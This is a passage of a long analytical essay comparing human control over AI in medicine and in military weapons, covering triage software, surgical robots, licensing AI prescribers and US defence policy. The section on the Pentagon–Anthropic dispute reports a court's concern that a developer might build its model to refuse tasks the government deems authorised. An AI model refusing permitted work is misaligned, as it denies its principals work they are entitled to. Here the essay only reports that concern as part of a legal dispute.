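A person using a chatbot can decide what to ask, when and how often to ask it, and whether to follow the advice. For someone who can't get an appointment, this is a real gain in control. She often has time to think about the advice, but she usually lacks the knowledge to recognise when it is wrong. In a lawsuit reported in Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a man alleges that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs, though no court has yet established whether this is true.

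The developer controls the chatbot's instructions, its updates and how readily it sends people to hospital. As with a sepsis alert, a lower threshold for advising an emergency visit means fewer missed emergencies but more unnecessary visits. A patient who would have to pay a large hospital bill might prefer a higher threshold, while one who lives alone and far from help might prefer a lower one. The chatbot could ask about this, as McDougall wanted treatment software to ask about side effects. Unless it does, the patient acts on the developer's judgement and may believe it is her own.

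The developer also holds the conversations, so someone who described their depression to a chatbot may have no say in who later buys the record. Character Technologies was in bankruptcy by October 2026, and WGMD's *Delaware Joins States Seeking Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that more than 20 states were seeking safeguards for users' private chats in any sale of the company's assets.

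### What patients say they want

Hospital patients seem to want AI to help without taking over. In 2025, Felix Busch and colleagues published a survey of nearly 14,000 patients in 43 countries. More than half had a positive view of AI in healthcare, but about 73% preferred doctors to lead decisions, and about 70% preferred explainable AI even if it was somewhat less accurate. A survey cannot show how much accuracy they would give up once they were ill.

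Online discussions show similar priorities. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (Nayan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6,514 Reddit posts that raised such concerns. Human oversight came up in 31.6% of them and safety in more than 29%, while fewer than 2% were about personally identifiable information. The forums included clinicians, so these figures do not represent patients alone.

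Townsend, Hodge and colleagues (2025), in *Cautious optimism*, asked 20 people in the UK, 17 of them from minority or marginalised groups, about medical AI. Their example was DAISY, a triage system that questions emergency patients through a tablet, measures their vital signs and sends its findings to a practitioner for approval. Participants were cautiously optimistic, but they worried about losing autonomy and about systems that would exclude people because of their language, disability or lack of technical skill. A right to ask for a human does little for patients who can't use the screen they have to ask through. Participants thought many parties shared responsibility for preventing such harms, but they placed it mainly with regulators rather than patients.

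## How does control in medicine differ from control in defence?

The idea of meaningful human control came to medicine from a debate about weapons. People in both fields worry that users will approve whatever a computer suggests. But hospitals treat people who usually want their help, while armed forces use weapons to harm people deliberately. Armed forces also work under different laws, have different evidence and face enemies who try to make their systems fail. A rule that makes sense for a weapon may therefore work badly for a sepsis alert.

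### How the idea entered the weapons debate

Richard Moyes, director of the British campaign group Article 36, coined the phrase "meaningful human control", according to Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare*. The group is named after the treaty article that requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. It began using the phrase in 2013, a year before states started discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In this debate, an autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets by itself once someone has activated it. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that the operator may not know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when and where.

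*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper Roff and Moyes wrote for the UN talks in 2016, starts from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates they should, without understanding the situation, is not really in control.

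The paper lists what strengthens control: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user about the aim, the technology and the setting; someone who can act and intervene in time; and someone who is accountable. Roff and Moyes wanted these elements in place before, during and after a conflict, and Article 36 called for control over each individual attack. They left open how much control is enough, because they thought states would have to settle that politically. Tracking and tracing were a later attempt to make the idea more exact.

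States have not settled the rules for lethal autonomous weapons. At a CCW conference that ended on 21 November 2026, the 128 members agreed to spend two years drawing up an instrument on them. Nearly 100 states had wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and any member can block a decision, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The agreement therefore leaves open whether the instrument will be binding. The United States had proposed five more years of work on a non-binding instrument, according to a Newsweek report cited in Banner and Backbone's *Banner Brief*.

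The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called the result a missed opportunity. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The law of war already requires attackers using these weapons to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, but it does not specify how much a person has to do before a weapon fires.

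### What the United States requires instead

US officials have avoided the phrase "meaningful human control". Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 instead requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace organisation, thinks officials fear that "meaningful human control" would invite scrutiny of existing weapons and require checks that slow a response.

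People can exercise this judgement well before an attack. In 2018, the US government told the UN talks that such judgement does not require manual control and that the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation. The directive therefore neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, but it does require realistic testing. Senior officials must also approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Garamone (2023) reports in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that commanders and operators must use them with "appropriate care" and within the law of war.

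The directive dates from 2012, and the latest published version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. In June 2026, the White House ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year in its *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The update was due in early September, but no new version seems to have come out by late November. Congress may also act. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) describes a provision in the annual defence bill that would keep humans in authority over lethal force.

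The update could change what counts as an autonomous weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that people still apply the term mainly to drones and munitions, even though the software that selects targets and assigns drones to them may make the lethal decision. Similarly, in medicine, none of the AMA's classes was a good fit for the software that determined how many radiologists read each mammogram in the MASAI trial.

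### Consent, benefit and the cost of waiting

A patient can usually refuse treatment and stands to benefit if it goes well, neither of which is true of a weapon's target. The patient can therefore hold some control herself, while in war usually only the attackers can exercise control on the target's behalf. The law of war requires them to consider civilians, but civilians can't ask someone else to review the decision to attack.

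Greater accuracy can answer more of the objections to AI in medicine than in defence. Most patients would have little reason to insist on a doctor if a retinopathy test never made a mistake, whereas a weapon that never made a mistake would still kill people. Banner and Backbone reports that Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told Al Jazeera that leaving such decisions to an algorithm raises "a fundamental ethical concern". Better test results can't answer that objection, but it applies much less to software that checks for eye disease.

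Autonomous medical systems also seldom choose whom to act on, whereas an autonomous weapon may choose both the person and the action. A bystander puts the defibrillator's pads on the patient, and clinic staff take the photographs for the retinopathy test.

The harm done by waiting also differs. By the threshold formula, staff should act on a 5% chance of sepsis if missing a case is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. With a weapon, acting wrongly may be worse than failing to act. If killing a civilian is 19 times as bad as letting a fighter escape, then by the same formula a soldier should hold fire until the probability that the target is a fighter exceeds 95%. The law of war doesn't set a figure, but Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not ratified, requires treating a person as a civilian in case of doubt.

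Waiting for a human decision is often dangerous for a patient with sepsis. In defence, waiting is usually safer for people a weapon might attack, but it can be deadly for soldiers who are themselves under attack. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. He also said legal reviews of such weapons should take no more than 10 days once reviewers have the information they need. The case for automation is therefore much stronger for weapons that intercept attacks than for weapons that search for people to kill.

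### Enemies and evidence

An enemy may try to deceive a military AI system, whereas a tumour doesn't disguise itself in response to a hospital's software. Directive 3000.09 lists jamming, spoofing (false signals) and decoys among the possible causes of failure, as the Federation of American Scientists notes.

This weakens the evidence from tests. As with medical devices, 3,000 test cases without a severe error suggest that the true rate of such errors is below 1 in 1,000, but only if later cases resemble the test cases. Suppose one type of decoy fools a weapon every time and would appear in only 1 in 10,000 test scenes. Testers would probably not see it. If the enemy discovered it and used it in half of all encounters, the weapon would be wrong at least half the time.

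Some people try to deceive medical software too. A patient may lie to get a sedative, which is one reason to keep controlled drugs out of Utah's prescribing pilot. But most patients want the software to get their case right.

Enemies can also interfere with human supervision. CSIS explains that most drones depend on a constant link to an operator, and that jamming can make them useless. This gives militaries a reason to let drones find and attack targets without an operator. A closed-loop insulin pump may also lose its connection, but the patient is next to it and can take over.

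Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues from experience that people should make lethal decisions in ground combat. In Afghanistan in 2009, he led a platoon of US Rangers through a 27-hour firefight. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching, so he authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software might have helped by flagging contradictions but cannot replace human judgement among rubble, civilians and hidden fighters. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where conditions are less confusing.

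His own error does not show that a person would do better than software, since he made it with the help of experienced soldiers and several sources of information. His point about the setting is stronger. A system that works over the open sea may fail in a street, much as software that reads normal chest X-rays well may misjudge one taken after an operation.

Researchers can also learn more from experience in medicine than in defence. In MASAI, they randomly assigned more than 100,000 women and later checked who had developed cancer. Nobody could ethically assign people at random to attack by different weapons, and after a strike it may be impossible to establish who the dead were. Militaries rely mainly on test ranges, simulations and exercises. CSIS wants US forces to experiment with autonomy in their exercises now. This would show how units use it, but soldiers playing the enemy may not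 think of everything a real enemy would try.

### Who can check the system

The FDA is independent of both the company that makes a medical device and the hospital that buys it, whereas the Pentagon itself reviews the weapons it wants to use. Its lawyers and senior officials can reject a weapon, and Congress can cut the weapon's funding, but no outside agency has to approve it first.

An October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, suggests that the Pentagon's internal review has gaps. The GAO surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously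 monitor the system after deployment. The office that teaches staff about these principles had filled only three of its ten positions. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage. Hospitals don't always test their software either, but they can usually still rely on some outside review of their devices.

Secrecy makes independent checking harder in defence. In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. Bloomberg saw the document, which envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. That would be a move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the Pentagon's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets, but outsiders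 have little means of verifying this.

Medical software can be secret as well, but researchers at the University of Michigan could test Epic's sepsis model without seeing how it worked, because their hospitals had the model's scores and the patients' records. Nobody outside the military has a comparable record of its strikes. Some secrecy is necessary, since publishing a weapon's weaknesses would help an enemy exploit them. A regulator with security clearance could still inspect the evidence without publishing it.

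One advantage the military has is a single chain of command. The organisation that sets the rules also trains the operators, tests the weapon and can order everyone to stop using it. In September 2026, Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare under a four-star officer, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Nobody in medicine has comparable authority. A developer can release a better sepsis model, the hospital can leave it uninstalled for years, and the nurse who receives the alerts can't change either decision.

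In practice, the military is less unified than its single command suggests. CSIS describes the Army, Navy and Air Force building overlapping systems, and all three services depend on private suppliers. A single command can also make the same mistake everywhere. Medicine's many independent parties are slow to coordinate, but a hospital can refuse a product that the FDA has cleared, and a university can publish evidence that it works badly.

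### Command responsibility and civil liability

A military commander can be criminally responsible for war crimes that subordinates commit. Under the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, a commander is responsible if he had effective control over the subordinates, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The United States is not a party to the statute, but its military courts can try its soldiers.

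Command responsibility holds commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes. It doesn't fit autonomous weapons well, because software cannot commit a crime. If a weapon mistakes a school bus for a military vehicle, there may be no guilty subordinate. Prosecutors would then have to show that the commander himself committed a crime, for instance by launching the weapon while knowing that it could not tell the two apart.

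Leah West, a law professor whose work Project Ploughshares discusses, thinks commanders who rely on such systems could be criminally liable. She thinks appropriate care requires predictable systems and more than basic training. It also requires commanders to hold back a system whose use might break the law of war, even if this puts their own forces at greater risk. Clinicians seldom have to make that kind of sacrifice, because they and their patients are usually on the same side.

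Civil liability is easier to establish in medicine than in defence. A patient has to prove negligence or a defective product, not a crime, and can receive compensation from an institution. US law bars most claims against the government over combat, and courts have often extended that protection to contractors. A family in a war zone may get a voluntary payment but usually has no right to one.

The threat of a lawsuit can give hospitals and developers a reason to improve. Command responsibility creates a different incentive because it falls on one identifiable person with authority over planning and training as well as the final action. Ramos told his commander at once that the decision to fire was his responsibility. Hospitals could copy part of this by naming an executive who answers for each system's threshold, staffing and monitoring. The nurse would then be less likely to take the blame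 for choices she did not make.

### A developer that wants to set limits

In 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, disagreed over how much control a developer can keep over the use of its technology. Anthropic's contract terms ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use the technology for any lawful purpose, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. In February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply chain risk, which required military contractors to cut commercial ties with it.

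The courts reached different results under different laws. On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the Pentagon's supply risk designation of Anthropic was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports her finding that Anthropic had no backdoor access to models deployed in national security systems. She also noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

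On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear the company would design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorised, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The rulings concern different kinds of control. A developer without access to a deployed model can't switch it off, but it can still train the model before delivery to refuse certain tasks.

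In medicine, regulators expect developers to set limits, because the FDA authorises a device only for the use its maker states. After the sale, the maker must still investigate serious problems and may have to correct or recall the product.

In defence, by contrast, NSPM-11 calls for contract clauses that prevent companies from blocking the use of a military AI system, or from disabling, degrading or materially modifying it, according to LexBlog's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). Small Wars Journal (2026) summarises the rule as a ban on disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval. Hospitals would welcome similar protection against unannounced updates to a language model, but they also need the developer to be able to stop a dangerous product quickly.

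The Pentagon has a good argument that an elected government, not a company, should choose among lawful military uses of AI. Anthropic's case is strongest when a developer has evidence that its model is too unreliable for a task. In medicine, a regulator could examine that evidence and impose a limit on every supplier. Without such a regulator in defence, a company can refuse to supply its own model, but the Pentagon may get a similar one from a less cautious competitor.

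### Can people exercise enough control beforehand?

Some critics think the demand for a human at the moment of attack is mistaken. According to Project Ploughshares, Roff has come to think that "meaningful human control" now suggests more physical control than people have over weapons in general. Nobody can steer an ordinary artillery shell once it is in the air. She thinks control over force lies in "processes, rules and institutions". She also worries that people will prefer older and more harmful weapons simply because someone presses a button.

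On this view, designers and commanders can control a weapon by limiting its targets, testing it, certifying it for particular conditions and deciding where to switch it on. The medical experiments give this view some support, since a person who approves each output may catch few errors or even add some. The 2016 paper by Roff and Moyes is also compatible with it, because they wanted a way to intervene in time but accepted that another system might have to do so when events move too fast for people.

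Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on many warships, can detect, track and shoot at an incoming missile without an order for each target. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last three kilometres in ten seconds, so a sailor has almost no time to evaluate it. An automated external defibrillator also acts in an emergency, using rules people set beforehand to determine whether a patient's heart rhythm calls for a shock.

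| | Defibrillator | Ship's missile defence |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can a shock treat this heart rhythm? | Is this object a threat to the ship? |
| Time to act | Minutes | Seconds |
| Who decides to use it | A bystander | The crew |
| Who can stop it | The bystander | The crew, if they react in time |
| A wrong action may harm | The patient | A friendly ship or aircraft |
| Who may try to deceive it | Normally nobody | The attacker |
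| Evidence from real use | Thousands of recorded decisions | Rare attacks, so mostly tests and exercises |

In both cases, people exercise most of their control before the emergency. Directive 3000.09 exempts some defences of this type from approval by senior officials, provided that an operator supervises them and they target objects rather than people. The exemption is reasonable because the system protects a known place for a short time, and the crew could be killed while waiting for approval.

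However, Phalanx also shows the limits of certification. In the 1991 Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, strips of material that confuse radar, to mislead an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx on a nearby US frigate, the Jarrett, was in automatic mode and aimed at the chaff, and some of its rounds hit the Missouri. Each defence did roughly what its designers intended, but the combination was dangerous. A defibrillator has fewer such interactions, which is one reason its test results are a better guide to its performance.

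Human judgement can also fail at sea. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. They believed it was descending towards them, although the ship's system correctly showed it climbing.

Control in advance can therefore be enough when the question is narrow, the system is used in conditions like those it was tested in, and someone can still decide when to switch it on or off. Defibrillators meet these requirements well, and missile defence on the open sea meets them fairly well. A weapon that searches a city for fighters does not, because neither its targets nor its surroundings are predictable. The reliability of certification also depends on who does it, and the GAO's findings are a reason to be cautious about leaving it to the Pentagon alone.

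### Do arguments carry over between the fields?

In *Health AI needs meaningful human involvement*, Hillis and Payne (2024) draw lessons for medicine from the military debate. They accept that war and healthcare have sharply different goals, but think both face the same questions about when, how and by whom decisions should be made. In each field, people have to judge how much risk to life is acceptable, assign responsibility clearly, and decide how much autonomy to give a machine. They also warn that using health AI on a large scale will often conflict with keeping people in charge of it, and they propose "meaningful human involvement" as the answer.

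Human review is hard to scale in both medicine and defence. At two minutes each, checking the UK's backlog of roughly 330,000 chest X-rays would take 11,000 hours. CSIS reports that it takes three to six people to hit a target with one small drone in Ukraine, and regards software as the only way to operate such drones in large numbers. In both fields, automation helps most where it removes human work, so requiring a person in every decision also removes much of the benefit.

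"Involvement" is a weaker requirement than "control", since a doctor who approves a hundred reports without reading them is still involved. "Meaningful" involvement has to exclude this kind of approval, but the military debate has not produced an agreed test for what counts as meaningful. Medicine may be better placed to develop one, because hospitals can measure how often reviewers catch errors. More people could also exercise control in medicine than in defence, since a patient may be able to decide for herself.

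In *Lethal autonomous weapons*, a BMJ editorial, Javorsky and two colleagues (2019) argue in the opposite direction. They call on health professionals to support an international ban, as many did with nuclear weapons. They argue that these professionals understand the risks of automated decisions and know the value of people who can take account of context, anomalies and weak data. They point out that the AMA speaks of "augmented" intelligence, and ask how anyone could justify replacing human judgement in killing if medicine insists on it in treatment.

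Even when the editorial was published, medicine did not always require a physician to make the decision. Defibrillators had been making decisions for decades, and the FDA had authorised IDx-DR the year before. The AMA itself now has a category for software that starts treatment without a physician. Anyone who accepts these systems can therefore reject the editorial's premise.

Medicine has let machines decide mainly where the question is narrow, the patient stands to benefit, and researchers can test the results. An autonomous weapon that hunts people does not benefit its targets, faces enemies who try to mislead it, and cannot be tested in a randomised trial. By medicine's standards, the case for letting it decide is therefore much weaker. This reasoning does not support a ban on shipboard missile defence, which comes closer to meeting those standards. It also does not show that a doctor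 must take part in every eye examination, because a good reason to keep people in control of killing may not apply there.

### Battlefield triage

When there are more wounded soldiers than medics can treat, someone has to decide whom to treat first. Software could help by combining vital signs from many casualties at once. In 2022, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a programme called In the Moment to study algorithms for such decisions. It chose triage partly because experienced people disagree about the right answer, so developers can't just train software on agreed answers. The programme explores whether an algorithm can instead follow the priorities of people whom others trust to decide, which leaves open whose priorities to use.

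The law settles part of that question. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment, and it protects wounded enemies as well as a country's own soldiers. A commander may prefer to treat people who can soon fight again. Suppose one surgical team is available for two casualties:

| | Casualty A | Casualty B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival if treated now | 60% | 99% |
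| Chance of survival if treated later | 0% | 95% |
| Chance of returning to duty tomorrow if treated now | 0% | 90% |
| Chance of returning to duty tomorrow if treated later | 0% | 0% |

Treating A first adds 60 percentage points to that person's chance of survival, while treating B first adds only four. Let *v* be the value of one soldier's return to duty tomorrow, compared with saving one life. Software would choose B if

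0.04 + 0.9*v* > 0.6

which means *v* > 0.62. The Convention in effect requires *v* to be zero, so the medic should treat A. A developer who included return to duty in the prediction target could break this rule without anyone on the battlefield noticing. Every recommendation would look like a medical judgement.

If triage software relied on sensors that only a country's own soldiers wear, it would have less data on wounded enemies and civilians and might rank them too low. Medics would need a way to enter their own observations and change the order. They might have to do this under fire and without a connection, so the system has to work when someone jams it, and medics have to practise working without it.

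In military medicine, the commander controls the helicopters and can decide that a flight is too dangerous, but medical staff decide the order of treatment. In the United States, triage software that meets the definition of a medical device generally needs FDA authorisation even if soldiers use it. The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 does not cover this software because it is not a weapon. The EU's AI Act exempts systems made solely for military use, so patients in a field hospital could lack the protections that the Act's triage rules will give patients in civilian emergency departments.

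A soldier whom the software ranks too low usually cannot sue the US government. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court barred service members' claims for injuries that arise from their service. In 2019, Congress created a way to claim for malpractice in military hospitals, but it does not cover treatment sites in combat zones. Finding and correcting such errors therefore depends largely on the military medical service, which can compare the software's rankings with its records of who survived.

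## Which party should control which decision?

Doctors' associations, lawmakers, engineers and philosophers have all proposed ways to divide control over clinical AI. Some proposals cover who decides about an individual patient, while others cover who designs the system or checks its results, so two proposals can both be right about the same system. A proposal that suits a defibrillator may not suit cancer treatment.

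### The physician keeps the final decision

In June 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted policies that treat AI as an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker. *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* (Pierce) reports that the AMA also wants regulations under which physicians lead any use of AI in healthcare. The World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' associations, has a more detailed position. Its "physician-in-the-loop" rule requires a licensed physician to review every AI output, and keep final authority over it, before it affects a patient's care (WMA, 2025).

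The best argument for this rule is that patients need someone who knows their whole situation and answers to them for the result. A doctor has a professional duty to each patient and can lose her licence for neglecting it. She can also carry on when the software fails, if she has kept her skills. The WMA therefore wants hospitals to offer refresher training, including simulations, and to write down how staff will work without the software.

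In experiments, doctors reviewing AI advice often followed it when it was wrong and ignored it when it was right, which is the main reason to doubt the rule that a doctor must approve the AI's decisions. The rule does the most harm where doctors are scarce, because patients there may wait a long time for an approval that adds little.

In its statement, the WMA accepts that AI may perform specific, well-defined tasks independently under human accountability, but it doesn't list those tasks or explain how they fit with a rule about every output. It also calls for a way to track AI recommendations and compare them with final decisions. A hospital with such records could keep the doctor's approval only where it helps, though her authority would then depend on evidence that her approval helps rather than on her profession.

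It is also unclear which professional should make the final decision. The WMA's rule requires a physician "rather than any user". But according to WHPA's *EB158 Individual Statement*, the WMA asked the World Health Organization's board, on behalf of dentists, nurses, pharmacists, physicians and physiotherapists, to let licensed health professionals in general keep final clinical authority. A nurse can silence San Diego's sepsis alert without asking a doctor, which this broader wording allows but the physician rule seems to forbid.

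The AMA's position has since become more flexible. Kallur reports that under its nonbinding October 2026 framework, clinical authority should be "earned through evidence" and can change as the evidence, performance or risk changes. This is hard to reconcile with the June policies, unless "authority" means permission to do a narrow task under a physician's supervision.

### Whoever can best prevent the error

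The October framework also ties accountability to each party's control and ability to prevent harm. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi similarly argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. In medicine, who that is depends on the error. A radiologist is best placed to notice an obvious bleed that the software missed. Only the developer can replace a bad prediction target, and only the hospital can add staff to a night shift.

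The number of cases each party sees also matters. Suppose an update raises the software's error rate for one group of patients from 2% to 4%. A doctor who sees 50 of these patients a year would expect two errors instead of one, which she could easily put down to chance. A hospital that sees 1,000 would expect 40 instead of 20, which it would easily notice if it counted errors. It would therefore be pointless to make the doctor responsible for finding this fault, however careful she is.

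The party that can detect an error often can't correct it. With a sepsis model, for example, the hospital knows which patients later turned out to have sepsis, but the developer controls the model. The developer could compare results from many hospitals, but only if they share their patients' outcomes. After a death, each party can plausibly claim that another was better placed to prevent it.

Supporters can reply that the parties should settle this before anyone uses the system. Under the AMA's framework, healthcare providers establish what the AI does, how strong the evidence is, what happens if it fails, what it may do and with what oversight, and who is accountable. The framework also recommends regular reviews of the evidence and oversight. A hospital could go further and write down who must report each kind of fault, who must correct it and how quickly. This would prevent many disputes,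 but a small hospital may have to accept whatever terms a large developer offers.

### A licence for software

A licence can permit some tasks and exclude others, as it does for pharmacists and optometrists. In *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?*, Mesko (2026) wants AI to have a similar scope of practice. AI might begin by renewing prescriptions for stable patients or prescribing from a short list of skin creams, and take on more as evidence accumulates. Mesko would also require prospective studies of patients' outcomes, software that recognises when to call a professional, and clear liability. He cites a viewpoint in the medical journal JAMA that argued AI could eventually make medical decisions independently if a new regulatory framework defined its responsibilities.

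Licensing software is attractive because it covers what the software does for patients, while device law and medical licensing now each cover only part of that. The FDA's idea of competency tests uses the same analogy with licensing doctors. A licence could also allow software to do a simple task it performs well, without first requiring proof that it can do everything a doctor does.

In the United States, the *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (H.R. 238) would let AI qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs. Representative David Schweikert introduced the bill on 7 January 2025. According to Policy Soup's *H.R. 238 (119th) Bill Overview*, an AI would qualify only if state law authorised it to prescribe and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it. In late July 2026, the bill was still with the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. Schweikert's 2023 version never got out of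 committee, and this one will lapse unless Congress passes it by early January 2027.

Schweikert argues that medicine must adapt to the rapid growth of medical knowledge, and that technology can save time and money. Stephan Fihn, a physician at the University of Washington, called the bill premature in ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025). The bill does not specify which drugs AI could prescribe, in which settings, or whether a physician would have to review the prescriptions.

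The two conditions would not require states to fill in these details, though a state could choose to, as Utah did when it limited its acne pilot to creams and gels. The FDA condition is also weaker than it sounds, because a product can meet it with emergency use authorisation or with 510(k) clearance, which often involves no trial of patients' outcomes. Utah's pilots might not qualify, because they rely on the state's agreement not to enforce certain licensing rules, and that agreement may not count as authority to prescribe under state law.

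In *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, the AMA rejects licensing AI as a physician. Its *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don’t call it doctor* distinguishes a tool that supports healthcare from the practice of medicine. This distinction is a good reason not to give software a physician's full licence, but it is less persuasive against a licence to renew a few drugs, which would not make the software a doctor.

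Discipline is a bigger problem because a medical board can influence a doctor by threatening her licence, but it can't influence software that way. Every copy can also make the same mistake, and an update can replace a version that passed its tests with an untested one. A workable licence would therefore have to belong to a company, cover one version and name the people responsible for it. Suspending it would stop every copy at once. This would protect patients much faster than disciplining doctors one by one, but people who depended on the software would lose access the same day.

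### When waiting harms the patient

*Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control* (Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues, 2019) argues that a surgeon's control should vary with what the robot does, how it does it and where in the body it works. ROBODOC, for example, prepares the thigh bone for a hip implant. Bone keeps its shape, so the surgeon can plan the cut beforehand and supervise without touching the controls. STAR, an experimental robot, stitched the intestine of an anaesthetised pig and beat expert surgeons on several measures. Soft tissue moves with breathing and blood flow, so the surgeon has to supervise such a robot more closely.

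Human control can also defeat the purpose of a robot. A robot that joined tiny blood vessels could help hospitals without a highly experienced microsurgeon, but those hospitals could not use it if only such a surgeon were competent to supervise it. Ficuciello and colleagues ask whether training could enable less experienced surgeons to supervise the robot well.

For emergencies, they consider two further steps. The robot could start its plan by default, leaving the surgeon a short time to veto it. More drastically, it could choose and carry out a limited task without the surgeon's permission. Their example is severe bleeding from an aneurysm (a bulge in a weakened blood vessel), which a robot inside the vessel might stabilise faster than a person could. They present this as speculative, and no such robot existed when they wrote.

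They call the second step "restricted unconditional autonomy" and place it between levels 3 and 4 on a scale from 0 to 5. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* defines a level 4 robot as one that could complete a whole procedure, but only after a surgeon had approved its plan. The emergency robot would do less than a level 4 robot but would also be under less human control, so a single scale describes it poorly.

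The error formula for human review can show when approval is worth the wait. As before, *e* is the error rate, *d* the share of errors caught and *f* the share of correct outputs overturned. Let *H* be the harm an error does, *c* the harm from each minute of delay, and *t* the minutes that approval takes. If the errors she adds are as harmful as those she catches, approval is worth waiting for when

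[*e* × *d* − (1 − *e*) × *f*] × *H* > *c* × *t*

Suppose a robot's plan is wrong in 4% of cases, and the surgeon catches half of these errors but overturns 1% of the good plans. Her review then lowers the error rate by 1.04 percentage points. If each error lowers the patient's chance of survival by 50 points, her review raises that chance by about half a point on average. If each minute of bleeding lowers it by one point, the review helps only if it takes less than about 31 seconds. These figures are invented, but they show that even a reviewer who improves the robot's decisions can make patients worse off by taking too long.

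Fast decisions aren't always made in predictable conditions. A bleeding vessel, for example, is the kind of soft, changing site where robots are hardest to trust. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* reports that most surgical robots still have little autonomy and that surgeons keep the power to take over in an emergency. Patients may also want surgeons to keep that power. In *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, every participant expected the surgeon to be physically present even if the robot performed the surgical actions.

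A surgeon can be present without approving every step, so these patients' wishes do not rule out a robot that acts first on one task. Ficuciello and colleagues would let robots do this only on selected tasks, based on comparisons between robots and surgeons. Ficuciello, Hamedani and Tamburrini also discuss the conflict between human control and patients' benefit in emergency surgery and microsurgery in a later chapter, *Meaningful human control of increasingly autonomous robots for surgery* (2024).

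### The aims of medicine

*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) begins with Edmund Pellegrino and David Thomasma's account of medicine as a moral practice that aims at the good of the sick person. In their view, medicine's "internal morality" comes from that aim and from the clinician's public promise to serve it.

According to Pellegrino, a clinician has to answer three questions: what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. Software can help with the first two. Omeljančiuk and colleagues argue that the third requires practical wisdom, a response to the patient's suffering, and responsibility for applying general knowledge to one person, and that AI has none of these.

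Omeljančiuk and colleagues reject the view that doctors should simply follow software that is more accurate than they are. They accept that a doctor who ignores a proven tool without good reason fails in her duty. But they argue that the tool's accuracy obliges her only to consult it, because a correct prediction does not settle what the patient has reason to choose.

They derive five requirements from this:

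1. Clinical judgement takes priority over the software's output.
2. No workflow forces clinicians to follow the software.
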